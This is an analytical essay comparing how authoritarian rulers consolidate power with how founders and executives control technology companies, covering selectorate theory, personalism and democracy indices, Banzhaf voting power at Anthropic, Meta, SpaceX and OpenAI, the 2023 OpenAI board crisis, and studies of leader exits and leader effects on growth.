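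Gehlbach and colleagues also note that the theory takes W and S as given, although a ruler who is consolidating power is trying to change them. Two of the theory's originators, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, have since addressed this in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (2022). They estimated leaders' risks of revolution and coup from factors such as the leader's health, and argue that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and make their regimes more autocratic when insiders are.

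The theory is hard to test because nobody can count a winning coalition directly. The original tests instead used a five-step scale, on which a regime placed higher if, for example, it was non-military or recruited its chief executive more openly. Most of these facts came from an existing measure of democracy, so a finding that regimes with large coalitions provide more public goods might only mean that democracies do. In 2008 Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone showed that the statistical method meant to separate coalition size from democracy did not do so, and that many of the reported effects of coalition size disappeared once they controlled for democracy properly. The theory's originators accepted the criticism of their method, ran new tests, and reported that coalition size still predicted nearly all of the public goods and private benefits they examined.

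Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson raised a problem in 2015 that matters more for the study of dictators. They argued that selectorate theory distinguishes poorly between autocracies, partly because it is so hard to say who belongs to the coalition or the selectorate in a particular case. More recent evidence is mixed. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) compared autocracies in which one person or a small elite holds power with more institutionalised ones. When they classified countries by how many branches of government could veto a policy, those with concentrated power had lower school enrolment and higher child mortality, as the theory would predict. When they used a measure of the leader's own control instead, the differences in enrolment and mortality were too small to rule out chance, although private investment was clearly lower.

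### Consolidation by legal steps

In executive aggrandizement, an elected leader weakens the checks on the government without a coup or a purge. Nancy Bermeo, whose article *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) popularised the term, described leaders doing this step by step through legal channels, such as a parliamentary vote, a referendum or a new constitution. In Hungary, for example, a governing party with two thirds of the seats in parliament adopted a new constitution in 2011 and lowered the judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, which opened many senior posts at once.

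The logic resembles that of Svolik's model. Parliaments change judges' retirement ages for many reasons, so each step has a possible innocent explanation, and few people will protest over one of them. With friendlier judges in place, the next step is easier. Unlike in Svolik's model, opponents can still use elections and courts early on, so they don't have to risk their lives to remove the leader. Because the steps are gradual, the concept is also hard to apply fairly. A government with a large majority is entitled to pass reforms its opponents hate, and an observer may not be able to tell reform from aggrandizement until several steps have accumulated.

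Consolidation can be uneven. Nord and colleagues found that the United States' score for legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century, while its scores for elections stayed stable.

### Measuring a ruler's personal control

Personalism is the degree to which power in a regime lies with the leader rather than with a party, army or other body. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz built the best-known index of it for their book *How Dictatorships Work* (2018). For each year of every dictatorship from 1946 to 2010, it records whether eight statements are true of the ruler.

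| Party and government | Army and security services |
|---|---|
| Makes access to office depend on personal loyalty | Personally controls the security apparatus |
| Created a new support party after taking power | Promotes loyal officers or forces others to retire |
| Controls appointments to the party's executive committee | Creates a paramilitary unit, presidential guard or new security force loyal to the ruler |
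| Faces no party executive committee, or one that merely approves the ruler's decisions | Imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial |

A statistical model converts the answers into a score between 0 and 1. The model accounts for how common each step is and how well it indicates a ruler's power, which a simple sum would not.

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda separated the index into its components again to find the order in which dictators act. Dictators usually start by appointing loyal people. In the army, 139 rulers started only by promoting loyalists, 84% of them in their first year. Only seven started with just a purge, and they lasted an average of 3.7 years. The 29 who purged the army as a second step, on average about six years after the first, lasted 16 years.

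The figures are better evidence of what dictators usually do first than of what keeps them in office. Only rulers who survived for several years could take a second step that late, so the second group excludes everyone who fell early. The figures therefore don't show that a ruler should appoint first and purge later.

The index records visible steps, which are an imperfect measure of power. According to Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union for 18 years without taking any of the eight steps. Colleagues may have restrained him, or he may not have needed to take them. A ruler who inherits an army that a predecessor has already purged could also score low and face little resistance. Some of the scoring depends on the coder's judgement, such as whether an appointment rewards loyalty or competence. The data also stop before Xi Jinping took power in China.

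Other scholars have built their own measures, and the results often differ. Blattman and colleagues compared six of them across autocracies and found correlations between 0.12 and 0.46, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Even the two that Geddes, Wright and Frantz produced, one sorting regimes into types and the other scoring rulers year by year, correlated at only 0.43. Augusto Pinochet's Chile counts as personalist for most of his rule on all six measures, but the classification of Mao Zedong's China varies. By contrast, eight measures of whether a country is an autocracy correlated at 0.73 or more.

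Blattman and colleagues found significantly slower growth under personalist rule with only two of the six measures. A claim that personalism causes some bad outcome therefore depends heavily on the definition used, as does a claim that a founder rules like a personalist dictator.

### Measuring the checks on a government

V-Dem's indices measure a country's institutions rather than its leader's power over colleagues. More than 4,200 scholars and other country experts contribute to the data. Several experts rate each country on matters of judgement, such as whether the government complies with court rulings, and a statistical model combines their ratings and adjusts for some raters being stricter than others. The Liberal Democracy Index scores each country from 0 to 1 on how closely it meets V-Dem's definition of a liberal democracy.

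By this measure, Nord and colleagues report, 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005, while the number becoming more democratic had fallen from 27 to 18. About 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies and only 7% in liberal democracies. The most common tactic was government censorship of the media, which had increased in 32 of the 44 countries. Averaged across countries, democracy was back at its 1995 level, but when countries were weighted by population it was back at its 1978 level, because several very populous countries have become less democratic.

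The yearly counts of democracies and autocracies are less precise than they look. Twenty-one countries were so close to the dividing line that Nord and colleagues put the number of democracies between 74 and 95.

A more serious criticism is that the experts themselves may be biased. In 2024 Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at indicators that need less judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic while the countries they rate stayed much the same. Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that simple indicators miss subtler damage and that they could find little evidence of such a bias. Executive aggrandizement makes the dispute hard to settle, because a leader who captures the courts but leaves elections in place barely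 affects a count of election results. Researchers need experts' judgement most in such cases, where it is also hardest to check.

V-Dem's indices also don't show who holds power behind the institutions. Two autocracies can have equally weak courts and legislatures even though a committee runs one and a single person runs the other.

### What rulers cannot do alone

All these theories assume that a ruler needs other people's cooperation. In Svolik's model the ruler needs allies, in selectorate theory a coalition, and in Singh's account an army that expects the government to survive. An elected leader who weakens the courts still needs legislators to pass the laws and officials to carry them out. A ruler who uses force still needs people to carry it out. Gehlbach and colleagues cite models in which a ruler who relies on the army to put down protests gives it the means to demand concessions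 or take over.

The philosopher David Hume made the same point in the eighteenth century. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like beasts, against their will, but had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who enforced his rule, like men, by their opinion. The need for such cooperation has limited every ruler so far, and writers on AI risk fear that machines able to do the soldiers' work could end it.

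## Can control inside a technology company be measured in the same way?

Like a ruler, a company's leader can lose office if the right people turn against them. Those people are easier to identify in a company because its charter sets out who may vote, on which questions and with how many votes. A listed company's filings are also public, whereas nobody can directly count a dictator's winning coalition. Votes are the obvious place to start measuring control, although a person's share of the votes can be a poor guide to their power.

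### Votes and power

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf showed that a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to their power. The six members of the board that governed Nassau County, New York, had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 of the 115 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass a motion, and nothing could pass without two of them. The member with 21 votes could therefore never change a result, despite having almost a fifth of the total.

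Banzhaf's alternative was to count how often a voter decides the outcome. Consider every way in which the other voters could divide into yes and no. A voter is critical in a division if the motion would pass with their support and fail without it. With n voters there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such divisions, so

Banzhaf index = (divisions in which the voter is critical) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

In the earlier example, three shareholders hold 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes. For each shareholder, the other two can vote in four ways, and the shareholder is critical in the two where they disagree, so each has an index of 2/4 = 0.5. With only two shareholders, at 51% and 49%, the first has an index of 1 and the second 0. Voting theorists call the first shareholder a "dictator", meaning a voter whose support is necessary and sufficient for a proposal to pass.

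The index is a special case of Dahl's measure of power, M. If all the other voters decide by tossing fair coins, a voter's index equals the probability that a motion passes if they vote yes, minus the probability that it passes if they vote no. A dictator scores 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible value of M. But the index measures power over only one kind of decision in one voting body, so someone who owns 51% of a corner shop also counts as a dictator.

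### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic's voting rules show that voting power depends on which decision is at stake. The rules took effect when the company sold shares to the public, in a sale completed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Founder LLC, whose members are seven co-founders, holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. The Class A shares that the public can buy carry the other 49.9%, however many Anthropic issues. Founder LLC is therefore a dictator in the technical sense on any question that needs a simple majority, and the public's power index is zero. As Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Anthropic warns buyers in the filing that they generally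 can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

This control has little to do with ownership. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns only about 2% of the company, according to a source cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, and the other six founders each own about as much.

The "dictator" here is Founder LLC, a legal entity that seven people control jointly. It votes as a majority of its members choose, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*, so any four of them control the share. One founder's vote is critical only when the other six split three against three, which happens in 20 of the 64 possible divisions. Each founder, including Amodei, therefore has an index of 20/64, or about 0.31.

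That figure assumes that the seven vote independently. If Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, always voted together, their joint vote would be critical in 20 of 32 divisions, an index of 0.625, and the index for each of the other five would fall to 0.25. There is no evidence that they do, but the example shows how much the index depends on an assumption that no filing can confirm.

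Lichtenberg reports that, under the filing, the Class F share votes the way the Class A votes split if most of the founders can't agree. Seven people who all vote yes or no always produce a majority, so on such questions the rule matters only if someone abstains or leaves. If one founder left and nobody took the vacant place, the Class A shareholders would decide whenever the remaining six split evenly. As a body they would have an index of 20/64, the same as each founder, as though they had taken the seventh seat. The founders can prevent this because they may name ranked successors in confidence, according to Dina (2026) in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven remaining.

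The Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than Founder LLC, can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust fills four of the seven board seats and the founders' votes decide the other three. The existing trustees, not an outside electorate, appoint new trustees.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) observes that these two powers can't be added together, because they aren't shares of the same vote. A merger, for example, ordinarily needs approval from both the board and the shareholders. The founders can block one in the shareholder vote, but the trust, which has no general vote, can choose most of the directors who would have to propose it.

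Boards appoint and dismiss chief executives, so the four directors whom the trust elects could, if they all agreed, dismiss Amodei over the objections of the other three. Whether the trust is therefore the dictator of the board depends on how its directors vote. If the four always vote together, they have an index of 1 as a bloc. If all seven directors decide for themselves, each has an index of 0.31. The second description fits company law better, since directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders rather than to whoever elected them. Popular AI adds that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. But directors who want to stay on the board have reason to consider the trustees' views.

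The trust can be challenged too. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an earlier safeguard against the trustees, which required a supermajority of stockholders that would increase over time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing's 2026 terms as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. Employees other than the founders receive a separate class of shares that carry votes only on limited matters.

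Amodei's formal position is therefore much less secure than that of a founder who personally holds 55% of the votes and elects every director. He needs the support of three other founders to control the shareholder vote, and his job depends on a board that the founders don't control. The seven founders as a group are far more secure against the public shareholders, who can't outvote them on anything that needs a simple majority.

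### Meta, SpaceX and OpenAI

At Meta, which owns Facebook, the corresponding power belongs to one person. Meta has ordinary Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. If a founder owns all the ten-vote shares in such a company, and they make up a fraction x of the total, the founder has a majority when

10x > 1 − x, or x > 1/11

According to the sociologist Jerry Davis (2026) in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?*, Mark Zuckerberg owns just over 9% of Meta but has an absolute majority of its votes, so he can choose the board that nominally oversees him. The directors could vote to dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them.

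SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, ruled out even that possibility when it sold shares to the public in June 2026. Davis quotes its prospectus, under which Musk can be removed from his posts as chief executive and chairman only by a majority of the Class B votes. Musk owns most of the Class B shares. A proposal to remove him therefore passes if and only if he supports it, which makes him a dictator in the technical sense on the question that matters most for comparing him with a ruler. Davis calls him "dictator-for-life" of SpaceX. Other investors and the directors cannot remove him without his support, but a court or regulator could still force him out. In 2018 Musk gave up the chairmanship of his car company, Tesla, to settle a case brought by the US securities regulator.

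OpenAI gives its chief executive, Sam Altman, no comparable block of votes. When it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received the right to appoint and replace all the company's directors, while holding about a quarter of its shares. The foundation is therefore the dictator in elections to the company's board. However, the foundation's board and the company's board had nearly the same members at the time, including Altman, so the directors were largely choosing themselves.

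| Company | Who elects the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, whose members Zuckerberg can replace |
| SpaceX | Musk | Musk, through his Class B shares |
| Anthropic | The trust elects most, the founders the rest | The board |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The board |

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School study "mission guardians", bodies that can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. Only three for-profit companies have ever had them, according to Fortune (2026): OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Fried argues that OpenAI's conversion did not solve the underlying problem. Three companies are too few to establish how well such guardians restrain a leader, and at two of them the arrangement has failed at least once.

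Dual-class shares are far more common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Among all companies that went public that year, 41% did, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. These figures cover only new listings and include companies whose founders have extra votes but no majority, so they don't show that half of technology companies have a dictator, even in the technical sense.

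### "Democracies" and "dictatorships" on the stock market

The best-known attempt to sort companies into democracies and dictatorships is *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2003). It examined about 1,500 large American companies a year during the 1990s and scored each by how many of 24 provisions protected its managers from its shareholders, with one point for each provision. One such provision is a staggered board, where only some of the directors face election each year. Another is a "poison pill", which lets the board dilute a hostile bidder's stake. Companies with 5 points or fewer were "democracies", and those with 14 or more were "dictatorships".

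A dollar invested in the democracies' shares in September 1990 would have grown to $7.07 by the end of 1999, compared with $3.39 for the dictatorships. After the economists adjusted for other known influences on returns, such as company size, the gap was about 8.5% a year.

This result doesn't measure the annual cost of bad governance. If investors know that a company's managers waste a tenth of its profits, they will pay about a tenth less for the shares, and anyone who buys at that price will earn a normal return. A gap in returns appears only if prices don't yet reflect the waste, or if the two groups differ in some other way. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick left open whether the provisions caused the poor performance.

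Later work weakened the result. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2013), in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, found no such gap between 2000 and 2008. They argue that investors had learned to take governance into account, and they found that companies with more of the provisions still had lower market values and poorer operating results. Johnson, Moorman and Sorescu (2009) had proposed that the original gap arose because the two groups contained different mixes of industries. When they allowed for this, the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

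The scores were also unreliable. *Cleaning Corporate Governance* (Frankenreiter, Hwang, Nili and Talley, 2021) compared the data with thousands of companies' charters and reported an error rate of more than 80% in the index. Each score is the sum of 24 entries, and a single wrong entry is enough to make it wrong, so the index could still be informative despite this error rate. But correcting the errors substantially weakened its link with returns.

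For studying powerful founders, the choice of companies is a bigger problem than the errors. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick left out every company with dual-class shares because their voting arrangements varied too much to compare with the others, so none of their "dictatorships" was controlled through the kind of shares Zuckerberg holds. A typical one might have had thousands of scattered shareholders and a salaried chief executive whom the board could dismiss at any time.

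The index would also work badly for companies like Meta. A founder with most of the votes doesn't need a poison pill, since nobody can buy control without the founder's consent, so the company could score as a democracy. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that after Anthropic's Class F share disappears, its board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. This would raise Anthropic's score by a point, even though its founders would lose their majority at the same time.

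Ritter's data on dual-class companies don't support the idea that shareholder democracy improves returns, either. Lichtenberg reports that dual-class technology companies that went public from 1980 onwards outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class underperformed them by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founders' control helps a company, because founders can insist on extra votes most easily when investors are already eager to buy. A company's share price is also poor evidence of whether its leader resembles a dictator, since the economies of some dictatorships have grown quickly too.

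### What the votes leave out

Both the Banzhaf index and the governance index measure the power of founders or managers relative to shareholders. In 1990 the "democracies" included Walmart, whose cashiers had no more say as employees than those of a "dictatorship". If a company removed every provision on the list, investors would gain power over its managers, but workers and users would gain none. "Dictator" and "democracy" here describe a different relationship from the one most critics of technology companies have in mind.

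Even within a company, formal votes can differ from effective control. Zinner reports that Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock after the offering, but they hold a class of shares with no vote on general matters, so their Banzhaf index is zero. Yet Anthropic buys computing capacity from both, and contracts can give suppliers rights that their shares don't, including rights over when the company can draw financing. Zinner adds that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

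The index also ignores persuasion, because it treats every division of the voters as equally likely. In 2021 a tiny investment firm called Engine No. 1 got three dissident directors elected to Exxon's board. Its own votes were negligible, but it persuaded three giant fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, to vote for dissident candidates. Davis presents this as a rare exception. Boards normally nominate candidates who run unopposed, so scattered shareholders can have all the votes and still have little influence over who runs the company.

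The personalism index records what rulers actually do, whereas the measures used for companies mostly record what the rules allow. A founder who has never overruled the board and one who replaces directors every year would have the same Banzhaf index if they held the same votes. Scoring conduct in companies too would make the measures more comparable, but it would require information about dismissals and boardroom arguments that companies seldom publish.

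A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. Colleagues cannot vote out a leader who has the deciding vote on their own removal, as Musk does at SpaceX. A leader without that vote may or may not be removable in practice. OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and did so, but he was back within a week.

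## Do company leaders and authoritarian rulers keep their positions by the same means?

Dictators and chief executives both depend on people who could replace them, and try to keep their positions by promoting loyal colleagues, removing critics and rewarding those who remain. These methods are less reliable in a company, mainly because the people around its leader can usually find a good position elsewhere, as the leader usually can too.

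### Selectorate theory in the boardroom

*Holding On To Power* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2024), an extract from *The Dictator's Handbook*, applies selectorate theory to companies as well as states. Within the selectorate, it distinguishes everyone with a formal say from the smaller number who actually choose the leader.

| Group | In the Soviet Union | In a listed company |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal selectorate | All adult citizens | All shareholders, often millions |
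| Real selectorate | Voting members of the Communist Party | Large individual and institutional shareholders |
| Winning coalition | A small group inside the party | Often 10 to 15 directors and senior managers |

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith put most listed companies in the same category as autocracies with rigged elections, because the leader relies on few supporters and has many possible replacements for them, which should make their loyalty cheap to buy. A chief executive can reward supporters privately with salaries, perks and share options. Dividends and a rising share price are equivalent to public goods, because they benefit every shareholder.

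Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's main example is Carly Fiorina, who became chief executive of the computer company Hewlett-Packard (HP) in 1999. She inherited a board of 14, including three relatives of the founders, and within two years it had shrunk to ten. In 2001 she announced a merger with a competitor, Compaq. Two of the founders' sons, Walter Hewlett and David Woodley Packard, failed to rally shareholders against her. The merged company had 11 directors, five of them from Compaq, and in 2004 directors' pay roughly doubled to at least $200,000. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith interpret these changes as a ruler's tactics, although they accept that Fiorina sincerely believed in the merger and that the pay rise may have been a coincidence.

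The tactics didn't keep her in the job. HP's shares fell from $53 the day before her appointment to about $20 when she stepped down under pressure in February 2005. Within a year, the leaders of the move against her had also left. The board had separated the posts of chairman and chief executive, but her successor, Mark Hurd, soon held both. He lost them four years later over a personal scandal, even though the company was doing very well.

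Bueno de Mesquita and Smith attribute Fiorina's removal to directors with large shareholdings, who lost more from the falling share price than any fee could make up. But Hewlett and Packard, their chief examples of such directors, had both left the board by 2002. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also measure the coalition sometimes by number of people and sometimes by shares held, so HP's board can count as either small or large. Their theory is hard to refute if the measure can be chosen after the event.

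A simpler explanation is that the directors had little to lose. In selectorate theory, supporters stay loyal because they would be much worse off if they lost their place. An HP director who lost a seat gave up a $200,000 fee but kept the fortune or career that had led to the appointment.

The account also assumes that the board chooses the chief executive. That was true at HP, but at Meta Zuckerberg ultimately decides, so the leader is the only member of the winning coalition. The account leaves out staff below senior management, who mattered more than the directors at OpenAI in 2023.

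### OpenAI in November 2023

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent controlled the company and chose its own new members. Two of its six directors were Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the chairman. The selectorate was therefore hardly larger than the winning coalition, as in a military junta. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect such leaders to reward supporters generously for their loyalty because those supporters are hard to replace. The other four directors all voted to dismiss Altman, and their votes were enough to remove him.

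They had prepared in secret. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four, had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, records that he sent a 52-page memo to the independent directors but not to the whole board. Helen Toner, another of the four, later testified that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, also supplied material. At the trial in May 2026, Murati said that Altman had told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Altman told the court that he was completely trustworthy. According to Quartz (2026), he called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said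 the board had told him only that he had been less than forthcoming with it.

The board announced its decision on 17 November and made Murati interim chief executive. Secrecy had kept Altman from organising a defence, but it also meant that hardly anyone outside the board was ready to accept the result. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, testified that he couldn't get clear answers about the directors' reasons. Courthouse News quotes him calling the affair "amateur city". In Naunihal Singh's account of coups, plotters try to convince everyone that they have already won, but OpenAI's directors didn't do this even though they had the votes.

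Brockman resigned in protest. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* reports that more than 750 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter three days after it was announced. According to the same account, Murati discussed with Altman his possible return while privately supporting the board's original decision. The officers Singh describes behave similarly while waiting to see which side will win, although Murati may simply have been trying to hold the company together.

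Employees could carry out their threat to leave because Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else. The American Bazaar reports that, according to Nadella's testimony, Microsoft had completed the legal work for a subsidiary to employ them within 24 hours of the dismissal, and estimated the cost of hiring Altman and his team at nearly $25 billion. Nadella made the offer because Microsoft relied on OpenAI for much of its AI technology, and he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

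Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Sutskever, Toner and Natasha McCauley left the board, while Adam D'Angelo, who had also voted against Altman, stayed on. Bret Taylor, a former joint chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI* reports that Nadella acknowledged messages in which he vetoed some proposed directors and approved others. GeekWire found that Altman took part in the same exchanges. The messages show that Microsoft, which had no vote on the board, influenced the choice of candidates, though not that it made the final decision.

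### The power to leave

Altman lost the support of the directors, the only people whose votes he formally needed, and still got his job back. In practice his essential supporters were the staff, without whom the board would have controlled very little, and Microsoft, which offered the staff jobs. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the board because it made the staff's threat to leave much more credible.

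Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee values a job at OpenAI without Altman at 60, a job found alone elsewhere at 40, and a job at Microsoft with the same colleagues at 70. Without Microsoft's offer, the employee will complain but stay, and the board can ignore the threat to leave. With the offer, the employee prefers to leave if the colleagues do too. The letter helped meet that condition because everyone could see how many others had signed.

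The signatures are weaker evidence of how many employees wanted Altman back. Once almost everyone has signed a letter, refusing to sign is conspicuous. Many employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal had put that sale in doubt. Staff at most companies could not make the same threat. OpenAI had a few hundred people with rare skills, and a richer company was willing to hire all of them at once.

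A dictator's officials seldom have such an offer. An AI researcher's expertise is just as useful at another laboratory, but a general's power comes from commanding particular troops and mostly disappears when the general leaves the country. No foreign government will hire an entire officer corps at the same rank and pay. The ruler can also treat an attempt to leave as treason, seize the property of those who go and arrest relatives who stay. Officials who want a different leader therefore often have to choose between obedience and a coup. OpenAI's staff could threaten their board openly without risking prison.

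In 2023, the staff's ability to leave OpenAI decided who ran the company. It protected the chief executive against the only body entitled to dismiss him, whereas people usually think of the freedom to leave as a restraint on leaders. Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk in 2017 that their own ability to leave would matter little once the company was on track to AGI.

### What leaders lose with their posts

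What happens to rulers after they leave office depends heavily on how they leave. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) compiled data on 2,130 leaders of 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. He called an exit regular if it followed the country's rules or conventions, as with an election defeat or a retirement, and irregular if it broke them, as with a coup. About 8% of leaders who left regularly suffered exile, prison or death within a year, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly. Of the leaders who left irregularly, 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% died violently.

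These figures overstate how much the manner of leaving matters by itself. Brutal rulers are more likely than mild ones both to provoke a revolt and to face revenge afterwards. Irregular exits also include assassinations, so some of the deaths may be the removal itself rather than a later punishment. Figures that combine both kinds of exit are lower, but still alarming for leaders. Democratic Audit's *It’s distasteful* (2016) reports that since the end of the Cold War, 23% of sub-Saharan African rulers who lost power went into exile, about 8% went to jail and 5% were killed.

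Exile can be comfortable. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, likens it to a "golden parachute", the business term for a generous payment to a departing executive. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii and Idi Amin of Uganda to a villa in Saudi Arabia. But an exiled ruler depends on the host government's continued protection, which the spread of international prosecutions has made less certain. Bashar al-Asad fled to Russia in 2024, and Andry Rajoelina of Madagascar was ousted in October 2025 (Africanews, *Madagascar's president joins growing list of ousted leaders*, 2025).

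Chief executives lose their posts fairly often and seldom suffer much for it. The economists Steven Kaplan and Bernadette Minton found that about one in six large American companies changed its chief executive each year between 1992 and 2007. The finance professor David Yermack found that more than half of 179 departing Fortune 500 chief executives received severance pay, and that the average package was worth $5.4 million. Some executives go to prison, but for crimes such as fraud rather than for losing a struggle with the board.

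The difference affects how far each will go to stay. Suppose being in office is worth 100 to a leader, a safe retirement 60, and exile, prison or death 0. Leaving with an 8% risk of punishment is worth 0.92 × 60, or about 55, so the leader gains about 45 by staying. With an 80% risk, leaving is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12, and the gain from staying is 88. Of two equally ambitious leaders, the one facing the higher risk would therefore accept far greater harm to remain in office, including harm to the country.

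Goemans argues that rulers choose policies partly for their effect on how they will leave office, not just when. He found that leaders who initiated international conflicts were less likely to be removed irregularly. In 1978, for example, Amin sent troops into Tanzania in pursuit of soldiers who had mutinied against him. This doesn't prove that starting a conflict protects a leader, because leaders may start conflicts when they are already secure. Losing a war certainly doesn't protect them. Amin lost the war with Tanzania and fell from power the following year.

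A board can also offer a chief executive $5 million to go quietly, and a court will enforce the contract. A dictator whose generals promise a safe retirement has no court to enforce the promise, which is also why Svolik's rulers and allies can't trust each other. The dictator may therefore stay in office long after both sides would prefer a deal.

Money matters less to founders, who may care more about the company than about any payment for leaving. Altman testified that he had poured years of his life into OpenAI and was watching it "about to be destroyed". A founder may fight dismissal as hard as a ruler would, but has less reason to fear the consequences of losing.

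### When one person decides

If one person makes the decisions, results should depend more on who that person is, and researchers have tested this in both settings. It is hard to establish for countries because a recession can bring down a government, making it look as if the change of leader affected the economy. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore examined 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of such deaths is unrelated to growth. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after, excluding the year of the death.

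Growth changes from one period to the next anyway, so they measured whether it changed unusually much:

J = average of [(growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2σ²/T)]

Here σ² is the normal variance of a country's annual growth and T is the number of years averaged on each side. If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1. For example, if annual growth has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and T is 5, then 2σ²/T is 2 × 25/5 = 10. A change of 3.2 points after a leader's death is then ordinary and contributes about 1 to the average, while a change of 6.3 points contributes about 4.

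J, which should be about 1 if leaders have no effect on growth, was 1.31 for all 57 leaders' deaths, 1.62 for the 29 autocrats and 1.00 for the 22 democratic leaders. Jones and Olken estimated that an autocrat one standard deviation better than average raises growth by 2.1 percentage points a year. Growth didn't consistently rise or fall after a death, which suggests that the leaders who died included both good and bad ones. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. The effect of leaders on growth was especially clear for nine autocrats who ruled without political parties, and undetectable for fifteen who ruled with them.

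Groups of nine and fifteen are very small, and failing to detect an effect among 22 democratic leaders doesn't show that there was none. Autocracies also differ from democracies in how they select leaders and how easily they can remove bad ones, so constraints on leaders may not be the whole explanation. The result also doesn't identify which leaders were good. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found few that were statistically distinguishable from zero.

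The corresponding study of companies, *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005), tests the idea that group decisions even out individual mistakes. If three executives' errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 6, the average of their judgements has a standard deviation of 6/√3, or about 3.5. A chief executive who decides alone should therefore produce more extreme results, both good and bad. Adams and colleagues present this as a version of the economist Raaj Sah's conjecture that autocracies perform more erratically than democracies.

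A study of 336 large American companies from 1992 to 1999 treated chief executives as more powerful if they were founders, were the only managers on the board, or also held the other top titles. It then measured the size of the movements in each company's share returns that did not follow the market as a whole. These movements were about 18.5% larger under a founder and 4.6% larger when no other manager sat on the board. Holding several titles had no clear effect. Companies with powerful chief executives did not perform worse on average.

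A chief executive's power made a difference mainly in industries where managers have a lot of discretion. Whether the chief executive helped to choose the directors had no detectable effect, which weakens the view that a hand-picked board is what makes a chief executive like a dictator. Adams and colleagues suggest that other senior managers may restrain a chief executive's daily decisions more than the board does.

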